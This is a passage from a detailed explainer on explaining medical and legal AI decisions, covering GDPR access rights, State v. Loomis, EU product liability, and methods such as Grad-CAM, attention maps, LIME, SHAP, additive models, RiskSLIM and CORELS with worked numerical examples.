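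A looser Article 22 would not necessarily weaken the right CK won, because that right comes from Article 15. If it led to more solely automated decisions, more people would be entitled to an explanation. The proposed limits on access requests threaten the right more directly. The first Council draft would have let organisations refuse a request if they could demonstrate an "abusive intention", and EDRi wants the law to state that a broad or exploratory request is not abusive. Someone who suspects a score is wrong but doesn't know why has little choice but to make a request of that kind.

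### The UK regulator's cancer example

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, has described how a hospital might explain a cancer diagnosis to a patient. In its *Example of building and presenting an explanation of a cancer diagnosis*, a neural network estimates the probability that an area on an MRI scan is cancerous. Because the network is opaque, its designers add saliency maps and class activation mapping, similar techniques that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the output. The radiologist gives the medical team the scan, the highlighted areas and the system's error rates. The doctors may then show the patient the picture, and they tell her how confident they are in the result after weighing the other evidence.

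The hospital also decides what other information to give her. It gives priority to the reasons for the result, its consequences for her, the system's safety and performance, and whom she can ask about it. It puts details of the training data and possible bias in a second layer of information, on paper or in an app. This tells her more than any of the American device rules require, and much of it would be useful whatever kind of model the hospital bought. A named person she can question may help her more than the picture.

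The example's weakness is that the hospital never tests whether the heat map shows what the system actually relied on. The ICO assumes that highlighting abnormal regions gives doctors a clearer view of the clinical basis for the prediction. The hospital trains staff to examine critically whether a result rests on appropriate logic, but gives them only the map to check this with. A patient could therefore be convinced by the map and misunderstand why the system flagged her scan.

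The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the UK version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow most solely automated decisions subject to safeguards but keep stricter limits on those that use health data. Because the ICO wrote its example under the old article, the example is not a reliable guide to current law. A hospital can still use it as a checklist of what patients may want to know.

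### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, later worked with Russell on a kind of explanation that companies could give without revealing how a model works internally. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2018) proposes telling people what change in the input would have changed the decision, to help them understand it, contest it or get a different decision next time. The CJEU came close to endorsing this method when it suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have led to a different result.

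Suppose a lender computes a score

z = −1 − 0.5 × (missed payments) + 0.04 × (income in thousands)

and approves anyone whose z is at least 0. An applicant with two missed payments and an income of 40,000 gets −1 − 1 + 1.6 = −0.4, and the lender refuses. With an income of 50,000 the score would be exactly 0 and the lender would approve. With one missed payment instead of two, it would be 0.1, and the lender would also approve. Both explanations are true.

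Under this method, the lender reports the closest input that flips the decision, so someone has to decide how many thousands of income equal one missed payment. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that input typically varies between people, then add up the results. If incomes typically vary by 20,000 and missed payments by one, a 10,000 rise in income counts as 0.5 and a change of one missed payment counts as 1, so the lender reports the income. If incomes vary by only 8,000, the same rise counts as 1.25 and the lender reports the missed payment. The same applicant with the same score would get a different explanation because other applicants' incomes were more alike.

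The choice of explanation affects what the applicant does next. If the lender tells her about the missed payment, she may check her file and find that the bank recorded it by mistake. She would have no reason to check if she heard only about her income, and a lender with careless records might prefer that. But only the income explanation shows her something she could change, since the missed payment is in the past, although the lender may have changed its formula by the time she earns 50,000. Companies could give both explanations at almost no cost, and a court that follows *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would have good reason to require both.

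Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the changed data, which is an advantage over a heat map. Counterfactuals suit models with a few named inputs. For a network that reads mammograms, the smallest change that flips the result may be a change in pixels too faint for a radiologist to see. That counterfactual would be true of the network but useless in deciding on a biopsy. A patient may also mistake a counterfactual for medical advice. Even if a lower insulin reading would have reduced someone's predicted risk of diabetes, lowering their insulin might not prevent the disease.

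### Loomis and the secret risk score

American defendants have no equivalent of Article 15 and usually have to rely on the constitutional right to due process. The best-known attempt is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis as the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. He scored as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

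COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not test whether his sentence rested on accurate information, that the program scored him by what groups of people had done, and that it improperly factored in his sex. The court rejected all three arguments, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, that the judge had other grounds for the sentence, and that using sex made the predictions more accurate.

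The court did restrict how judges use the program. They may consider a score when deciding, for example, whether someone can safely serve a sentence in the community, but the score must not determine that decision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Reports that contain COMPAS scores must also carry warnings that the company keeps the weights secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about how it classifies minority offenders.

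The court's reasoning about accuracy is weak. Loomis could correct a wrong entry in his criminal record but could not find out whether the formula gave that record too much weight. A judge who already takes a long record into account also needs to know how far the score repeats it. A warning that the weights are secret doesn't help with this. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem, and that the justices got few answers when they asked the lawyers how it worked.

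Under the CJEU's approach to trade secrets, the Wisconsin judges could have examined the weights in private before deciding what Loomis might see. The GDPR itself would not have helped him, because it does not govern criminal courts. Courts have less reason to accept secrecy if a simple published rule can predict rearrest about as well as a secret one.

### Liability for harm

Patients in the EU have a stronger legal remedy after an injury. Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, and it counts software as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

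Suppose the mammography model had given the woman a low score, the clinic had sent her home, and doctors had found an advanced cancer a year later. She would have to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The missed cancer alone would not prove a defect, because even a model that works as its maker describes misses some cancers. She would need evidence of a fault, such as the model relying on traces of a particular scanner, and she would have little chance of finding it alone if the model were a black box.

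Articles 9 and 10 of the directive make this easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with trade secrets protected, and to present it in a form that people can readily understand. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal role, the court will presume it once she shows that it is likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of such complexity. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

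The maker of a black box therefore risks having to prove that a fault nobody can see did not cause the harm. An interpretable model would make this easier if it had worked properly, but it would also make a real mistake much easier to prove, so some manufacturers' lawyers may not recommend one. Training and testing records will probably matter more than explanations in most cases, because they could show whether the company had checked the model on other scanners.

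The directive does not cover the radiologist, whose liability depends on national law. In the United States, juries often decide such cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. If an AI system had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. Participants were not similarly lenient toward doctors who rejected a recommendation of unusual care and gave standard care instead.

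In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the lung cancer case, about 79% sided with the patient if an AI system had flagged the abnormality, and about 64% if the system had missed it too. For the brain bleed, the figures were about 73% and 50%. Both experiments used short written cases and participants who answered alone, whereas real jurors would hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. Still, radiologists who expect jurors to think this way have a reason to order a biopsy whenever the model gives a high score, even if they believe the model is wrong.

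A faithful explanation might help such a radiologist, who could record that the model had mistaken a scar for a tumour. Bernstein and colleagues tested the effect of simpler information, telling participants how often the AI system raised false alarms. Participants who were told this were more willing to excuse the radiologist for disagreeing with the system, though the effect was much smaller for lung cancer than for the brain bleed.

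## Explaining a finished model with heat maps and feature scores

Most developers who offer an explanation add it after they have trained the model, which makes it a "post-hoc" explanation. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) reviews 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 that applied explainable AI to scans for cancer. Of these, 305 (82%) relied on post-hoc explanations, 21 (6%) relied on models that were interpretable by design, and 45 combined the two. These figures describe published research, not products on sale. The search may also have missed work in computer science journals, so the real share of interpretable models could be somewhat higher.

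Developers use post-hoc methods largely because they are convenient. These methods work with many kinds of network and don't change the model, so its accuracy stays the same. They also produce a picture or table that a company can put in a regulatory file and a hospital can put in a patient's record. Many developers also believe that transparent models can't handle medical images. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) repeats this view, which Rudin disputes.

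Fotopoulos warns that explanations could become a "checkbox" feature, and the review's other figures support that concern. Only 193 studies (52%) reported any check of their explanations. The most common check, used in 104 studies, was to ask doctors or other users for their opinion. This usually meant judging whether the explanations looked reasonable, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Just ten studies relied on quantitative metrics, most of which measured the quality of the predictions rather than the explanations. Only 45 studies (12%) reported even partly building their model into a decision-support system, although the share rose from 6% in 2017–2023 to 17% in 2024.

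### Grad-CAM

The best-known heat map method is Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. Of the 46 mammography studies in the review, 19 used it. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed it for convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image to detect patterns. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, that records how strongly its pattern appears at each place. Channels in the later layers respond to more complex patterns but still roughly record position, so Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer.

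For the 55-year-old woman's mammogram, it would work as follows:

1. The program runs the image through the network and saves the channels of that layer, along with the raw score for "cancer" before the network converts it to a probability.
2. For every cell of every channel, it computes a gradient, meaning how fast the score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients across each channel. The average is the channel's weight.
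4. At each position in the grid, it multiplies each channel's number by the channel's weight, adds up the results and replaces any negative total with zero.
5. It enlarges the grid to the size of the mammogram, fills in the gaps by interpolation and adds the colours.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

wₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

where y is the score for cancer, Aₖ(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of channel k, Z is the number of cells in the grid, and L is the heat map.

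Suppose the layer had only two channels. One responds to thin radiating lines and has a weight of 0.5, and the other responds to smooth borders and has a weight of −0.3. In a cell over the woman's mass, the channels have the values 4 and 1, so the cell gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 and turns red. In a cell over normal tissue, the values are 0 and 3, so the total is −0.9, which becomes 0, and the cell stays clear. A real network has hundreds of channels, and they aren't labeled with what they respond to.

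Selvaraju and colleagues compared their method, Grad-CAM, with an older one, class activation mapping, which required developers to change the network's final layers and retrain it. On a standard set of photographs, that change raised the network's error rate from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM doesn't alter the network, so it leaves the error rate unchanged. It also takes little computation, requiring one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass.

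But the map is coarse. In VGG, one of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, the last grid has only 14 × 14 cells. On a mammogram 24 cm tall, each cell would be about 1.7 cm tall, which is larger than many cancers found at screening and far wider than a spicule. Networks for mammography can have finer grids, but interpolation still makes any map look more precise than it is. A smooth red contour that seems to follow the edge of the mass may come entirely from the enlargement in step 5.

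The main problem is that step 4 adds the channels together, and a finer grid would not solve it. The 1.7 over the woman's mass came from a channel that responds to radiating lines, but a channel that responds to dense tissue could have produced the same number in the same place. A radiologist who wants to know whether the 85% reflects the spikes, the density of the mass or the old surgical scar would see the same red patch in all three cases. Selvaraju and colleagues noticed this limitation with a photograph of a cat. Their map located the animal but was too coarse to show why the network had chosen "tiger cat", so they multiplied it by a more detailed map, which brought out the stripes. The same technique might bring out the spikes on a mammogram, but the radiologist still couldn't tell whether their shape or their brightness had raised the score.

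Grad-CAM is better at exposing crude errors than subtle ones. If the red patch lies on a text label in the corner of the image, the developer has good reason to suspect a confounder, even without knowing which property of the label mattered. A confounder in the same place as the mass, such as a scar, is much harder to catch.

### Attention maps in digital pathology

If the woman has a biopsy, a pathologist will examine the tissue under a microscope, and the laboratory may scan the slide so that a model can analyse it too. A scan can contain billions of pixels, too many for a network to process at once, so developers cut it into tiles. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) uses tiles of 256 × 256 pixels, each about an eighth of a millimetre across. A slide usually yields more than 1,000 tiles and often more than 10,000 (*xMIL*; Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024). The training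 label, such as "cancer", applies to the whole slide, and usually nobody has marked which tiles contain the tumour.

Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed a way to train a model on such labels. A network first turns each tile into an embedding, a list of perhaps 1,024 numbers that describes it. A small additional network gives each embedding a score, and the program converts the scores into weights that are all positive and add up to 1:

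aₖ = exp(sₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

z = Σₖ aₖ × hₖ

Here sₖ is the score of tile k, aₖ its weight and hₖ its embedding. The weighted sum z describes the whole slide, and a final classifier turns it into a probability of cancer. The software draws the heat map by colouring each tile according to its weight.

Ilse and colleagues wanted the attention weights to show which tiles had triggered a diagnosis. One reason they gave was that the GDPR should entitle people to an explanation. Innani and colleagues point out that these weights are part of the model's own computation, whereas Grad-CAM runs afterwards. An attention map therefore shows the weights accurately, but the weights alone don't explain the result.

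A simplified slide with three tiles shows why. Suppose each embedding is a single number, positive if the tile resembles cancer and negative if it resembles healthy tissue. The tiles have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of −2, 3 and 0. The weighted sum is −1.4 + 0.6 + 0 = −0.8, which a standard conversion turns into a 31% probability of cancer. If the first tile's value were +2 instead, the sum would be 2.0 and the probability 88%. The heat map shows only the weights, so it would be identical in both cases, with the first tile in red, even though that tile counted against cancer in one case and for it in the other.

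Ilse and colleagues themselves called the weights only a proxy for each tile's score. *GCE-MIL* (2026) adds that developers train the weights solely to classify the slide accurately, then reuse them for a different purpose, as evidence.

The software that draws the map can make this worse. It often rescales the weights so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, so every slide has a bright red tile, even a slide with no tumour. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) compared heat maps for areas of five slides from a public collection. On tumour-free slides, the attention maps always had strong red regions that looked like cancer. An alternative map, based on an estimated probability of cancer for each tile, correctly showed most of those regions as negative.

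Hense and colleagues give an example in which it mattered whether evidence counted for or against a prediction. They trained a model to predict human papillomavirus (HPV) infection from slides of head and neck tumours. The model wrongly classified one infected patient's slide as negative, and the attention map did not help explain the error. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation, a post-hoc method that traces the output back through the network and gives each tile a positive or negative share. The resulting map showed evidence for HPV at the border of the tumour and stronger evidence against it inside. A pathologist who examined the border found a high density of lymphocytes, immune cells that often accompany HPV in these tumours. The model had detected a real sign of infection but had given more weight to other tissue.

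A signed map is clearly better for investigating errors, and developers could use it with existing models. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) recommend such methods in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* after finding most attention maps unfaithful. But even a signed map shows only where the evidence lies. As Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symb-xMIL*, heat maps don't explain how a model combines evidence from different regions. A model might, for example, treat lymphocytes as a sign of HPV only when they lie next to tumour cells. Negative results are also hard to explain with a map. If a model finds no cancer, the evidence is the healthy appearance of all the tissue, and Qin and colleagues note that the map may highlight the whole slide. They propose showing pathologists a counterfactual instead, an altered image of the tissue that would change the model's prediction.

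Pathologists can check a map most easily when they already know what the model should have found. A map for a tumour detector should be red over tumour cells, and any pathologist can see whether it is. Yadav and Gupta (2026), in *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care*, describe a harder case, a test that predicts from ordinary slides whether a bowel cancer has a particular defect in DNA repair. Its makers use attention maps to show which tissue drove the prediction. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues list this among the tasks that pathologists cannot perform reliably, because there are no well-established visual signs to look for. A pathologist could therefore spot an absurd map, such as one that highlights a fold in the tissue, but would struggle to tell a good map from a mediocre one, even though these are the tests that doctors would most like explained.

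### LIME

Grad-CAM and attention maps require access to a model's internals. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) does not, so a hospital could apply it to a program whose internals the vendor keeps secret, as long as the hospital could run the program many times. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain any classifier's individual predictions.

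To explain a model's output for an image, LIME first divides the image into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or texture. It makes many copies of the image with randomly chosen patches covered and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which patches were visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each patch's coefficient in the formula estimates how much that patch contributed to the output. *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases* (2020) used this method on images of lymph-node tissue, covering the patches in black and plotting their contributions in red and blue.

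The division into patches limits what LIME can explain, because segmentation "defines the interpretable regions" (*When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, 2026). Spicules are thin and faint, so the software might group them with the surrounding fat, and the spiky edge could not then receive its own share. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which drew on work with medical images, reports that noise can also change the patches and therefore the areas that LIME marks as important. It proposes letting people draw the patches by hand. A radiologist could then outline the spicules and test their importance directly, though this takes time and helps only with features the radiologist has already noticed.

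Innani and colleagues warn that covering patches also creates artefacts that distort the shares. Real tissue contains no solid black squares, so the model may be responding to the square itself and not to the absence of what it covers.

### Shapley values

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, uses a rule from game theory to give each input a share of the model's output. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the rule to divide a team's winnings among its members, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted it to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP is most useful when the inputs have names, as in a table of blood values or scan measurements. Fotopoulos found that 50 of 139 studies of CT scans used SHAP, compared with 3 of 46 mammography studies. Yang and Liu (2026) report in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with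 electronic health record in oncology* that SHAP combined with models built from many decision trees is now the dominant approach in cancer research based on patient records.

Suppose a simpler model estimates the woman's risk of cancer from two inputs, the edge of the mass and her age. Its estimate is 10% with neither input, 40% with only the spiky edge, 20% with only her age, and 70% with both. Together, the two inputs raise the estimate by 60 points, which SHAP divides between them.

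The edge adds 30 points if the model receives it first, but 50 if the model already has her age. SHAP calculates each input's contribution in every possible order and takes the average:

| Order | Points added by the edge | Points added by age |
|---|---|---|
| Edge, then age | 40 − 10 = 30 | 70 − 40 = 30 |
| Age, then edge | 70 − 20 = 50 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 40 | 20 |

The edge gets 40 points and age gets 20, which add up to the full rise of 60. For a model with M inputs, the general formula is

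φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the share of input i, S runs through every set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v is the model's average output when only the listed inputs are known. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before input i. With two inputs it is always one half, as in the table.

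Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only additive division with three properties:

- The shares and the starting value add up to the model's output.
- An input that is missing gets no share.
- If a change to the model makes an input contribute more, or the same, whatever the other inputs are, its share does not fall.

LIME's usual settings don't guarantee all three. The theorem is a good reason to prefer SHAP to an improvised way of dividing the points, but it doesn't establish that two shares are enough to describe the model.

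In this case the SHAP shares don't show that the two inputs interact. On its own, the edge adds 30 points and age adds 10. The remaining 20 points appear only when the two occur together, and SHAP splits them equally, giving shares of 40 and 20. Another model might give risks of 10% with neither input, 50% with the edge alone, 30% with age alone and 70% with both. Its inputs don't interact, but the shares are still 40 and 20.

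The difference would matter if the radiologist decided the spikes were only scar tissue and wanted to disregard them. Subtracting the edge's 40 points from 70% leaves 30%, which is correct for the model without interaction. The woman's model gives 20% based on her age alone, and it might give less if the input also included a smooth edge. Yang and Liu recommend reporting interactions separately, which would show the 20 shared points.

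The number of calculations also grows quickly with the number of inputs. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million possible sets of known inputs, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample of these sets or uses shortcuts for particular types of model. Yang and Liu warn that the shares can change considerably when researchers recalculate them on a different sample of patients, especially if the outcome is rare, as many outcomes in cancer care are. They advise developers to publish a range for each share. A share of 40 points for the edge looks much less exact with a range of 25 to 55.

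### Baselines and correlated inputs

The starting value of 10% is an average over a reference group of patients that the developer chooses. For a model that simply adds up independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee show that an input's share is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the group's average. Suppose each year of age adds half a point of risk. If the reference group has an average age of 45, the woman's age of 55 counts for +5 points. If the average is 65, it counts for −5. Her age would be reported as raising her risk in one case and lowering it in the other, although the model and its estimate were the same. Both statements are true only as comparisons with a particular group, so a report that doesn't name the group is incomplete.

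Correlated inputs cause a more serious problem. Suppose the developers of the two-input model add a computer measurement of how rough the edge is, and it always agrees with the radiologist's description. The measurement adds no information, so the estimated risk is still 40% with either or both edge inputs and 70% once age is also known. Averaged over the six possible orders, the radiologist's description now gets 18.3 points, the computer measurement 18.3 and age 23.3. Age now has the largest share, even though the model's estimate for every patient is unchanged. Yang and Liu say that SHAP distributes credit among correlated inputs arbitrarily. This is slightly unfair because the rule is fixed, but the result does depend on how many times the developers recorded the same fact. They suggest grouping such inputs before calculating the shares, which would largely solve the problem here because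 the two edge inputs would count as one and get 40 points again.

In this example, the computer measurement would get 18.3 points even if the model ignored it completely, because knowing the measurement reveals what the radiologist's description must be. An explanation that credits an unused input is hard to call faithful. Software can avoid this by treating the inputs as independent and filling in the unknown ones with values from other patients, which would give the unused measurement no points. But this can create impossible patients, such as a woman of 30 who went through the menopause 20 years ago. The training data included no one like her, so the model's output for her may be meaningless, yet it affects the shares calculated for real patients. Developers have to choose between these two faults, and a doctor who receives only the finished table can't tell which one it contains.

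For a model with two inputs, the developer could more simply give the radiologist all four risks: 10%, 40%, 20% and 70%. These describe the model completely for a woman of this age with a spiky mass. They show the interaction and what remains if the radiologist disregards the edge. The list soon becomes too long as the number of inputs grows, unless the developer builds the model so that its inputs combine in a simple way.

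## Interpretable scores, rules and additive models

Interpretable design is most mature for tables of data, such as patient records and court files. The columns already have names, like "age" or "previous arrests", so a person can follow a model that combines them in a simple way.

### Additive models

A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used a version that also lets some inputs interact in pairs:

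g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the predicted probability, and g converts it to log odds, the logarithm of the odds. β₀ is a baseline, fᵢ is the curve for input xᵢ, and fᵢⱼ is a grid of values for a pair of inputs, which the software draws as a heat map. Logistic regression, a standard method in medicine, is the special case where every fᵢ is a straight line and there are no fᵢⱼ terms.

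To read a curve, a doctor finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and reads the curve's height there, which is positive if the value raises the risk and negative if it lowers it. The program adds the heights from all the curves to the baseline and converts the total s to a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). In Caruana and colleagues' model of deaths from pneumonia, the baseline is about −2.2, or a 10% risk. Being under 50 contributes about −0.25 and being 86 about +0.35. If all the other terms are zero, the younger patient's risk is 8% and the older one's is 14%. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise the 86-year-old's risk to 30% or more.

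The model calculates its predictions from these curves, so they explain it faithfully. It gives interactions between inputs separate terms instead of folding them into the contributions of single inputs. The software first fits the single-input curves, then ranks all possible pairs of inputs by how much of the remaining error they explain. The pneumonia model kept 10 of 1,035 pairs. One of them shows that risk rises with age in patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer, the youngest have the highest risk.

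### The asthma finding

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, and on one dataset a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients, because another program, which learned if-then rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

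The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that made their risk low. The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what similar patterns it had learned. For example, it might have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they too received aggressive treatment.

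Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. It had 46 inputs, including age, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. They trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also predicted which patients of a large hospital would be readmitted within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs and training on 195,901 patients. The opaque models in the comparison, random forests and LogitBoost, combine many decision trees.

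| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |

The additive model with pairs matched or beat the opaque models, though the differences were small. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the 1990s network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, which would put it roughly level with the additive model.

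Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. This time a doctor could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the predictions overall. Removing asthma from the data and retraining would be less safe, because part of the pattern could shift to a correlated input such as chronic lung disease.

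Redrawing the curve also has a weakness, because the new value has to come from a doctor's judgement. The data cannot show how dangerous pneumonia would be for asthmatics without intensive care. The corrected model would probably score slightly worse on the test patients, because the asthmatics among them received the same intensive care, so a developer who chose models by AUC alone would discard the correction.

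Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, adds heart disease to the list. It suggests that the 1990s network had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, and that nobody noticed because the rule-learning program had not found them. If the network had learned them, the researchers were right to be cautious about using it.

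Whether such a pattern is a fault depends on the model's purpose. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that the uncorrected model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under usual care. The model needs correcting before doctors use it to choose treatment.

The heart rate curve also exposed a fault in the records. It had an odd shape, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

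### Scores with whole-number points

Doctors often use scores they can add up without a computer. Developers usually make one by fitting a logistic regression and rounding its coefficients, or by asking a panel of experts to choose the points. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, show that rounding can remove useful inputs and distort the predicted risks. Their method, RiskSLIM, searches for the best whole numbers directly. It minimises

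(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of inputs used)

where n is the number of patients, sᵢ is patient i's total score, and yᵢ is +1 if the patient has the disease and −1 if not. The first part grows when a score points strongly in the wrong direction. C₀ is a small penalty for each input. The developer can limit the points to the range from −5 to 5, cap the number of inputs, or require that a known risk factor never lower the score.

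Checking every possible score would take too long, since 14 inputs with 11 possible point values each give about 380 trillion combinations. RiskSLIM instead divides the possibilities into regions and calculates a limit that no score in a region can beat. If that limit is worse than the best score found so far, the program discards the region. When no remaining region could hold a better score, the best score found is provably optimal for the training data and the developer's restrictions.

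Ustun and Rudin used the method on 961 mammography cases and obtained this score, which is optimal among those with at most five inputs:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Irregular shape | +1 |
| Age 60 or over | +1 |
| Oval shape | −1 |
| Obscured margin | −1 |
| Circumscribed (sharply defined) margin | −2 |

| Total | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of cancer | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% |

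Suppose the 55-year-old woman's spiky mass also has an irregular shape. She gets one point for the shape and none for her age or the mass's margin, which is neither obscured nor circumscribed. Her total is 1, which corresponds to a 73% risk. The radiologist can see that the spikes, which may be scar tissue, did not directly raise the score. If the radiologist thinks a scar also explains the irregular shape, removing that point lowers the risk to 50%. This correction is rough because the model had no information about scars.

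The score depends heavily on how the radiologist describes the mass. A colleague who called it oval would get a score of −1, which corresponds to a 27% risk. The score also can't be used to rule out a biopsy under the 2% rule, because its lowest listed risk is 4.7%. One reason the listed risks are so high is that 46% of the cases in the data were cancers. In a clinic where 30% were cancers and the findings were just as informative, the woman's risk would fall from 73% to about 57%, and the lowest risk would fall to 2.4%.

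On cases held back from training, the RiskSLIM score had an AUC of 0.843. Scores made by three common rounding methods did about as well, with AUCs from 0.832 to 0.846, but their predicted risks differed from the observed ones by an average of 8.5 to 16.2 percentage points, compared with 5 for RiskSLIM. This gap matters for biopsy decisions because the radiologist compares the predicted risk with a threshold.

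When a score is proven optimal, doctors can also see how much their own requirements reduce its performance. Neurologists working with Ustun and Rudin wanted a score with at most four inputs to predict seizures in intensive care. The best one that met their requirements had an AUC of 0.801. A fifth input raised it to 0.816, but they decided that the gain wasn't worth the extra time it would take to check another input. A regression with 29 inputs and no such restrictions reached 0.844.

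### Rule lists and COMPAS

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, of which the first that applies decides the prediction. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present a program called CORELS that finds the best short list. Rudin is a co-author of this paper too. From records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced the following list to predict reoffending within two years:

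1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

CORELS minimises a score, which is the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty λ for each rule. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct more than 1% of all predictions to lower the score. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and is wrong for 33% of defendants, so its score is 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. CORELS then considers a list whose first two rules already misclassify 35% of all defendants. Later rules cannot undo those mistakes, so any list that starts this way scores at least 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37. CORELS discards all such lists without examining them. On the datasets that Angelino and colleagues tried, it generally found the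 best list in seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes.

The list predicted correctly for 66.5% of defendants, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, the secret program in the Loomis case. COMPAS bases its scores on 137 questions, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article on risk assessment tools. A defendant could see at once that the list flagged him for being male and 20, and could argue that this is unfair, which Eric Loomis had no opportunity to do with his COMPAS score.

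Dressel and Farid compared COMPAS's predictions with those of ordinary people. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, a reply to their study, they recruited 400 people online and showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

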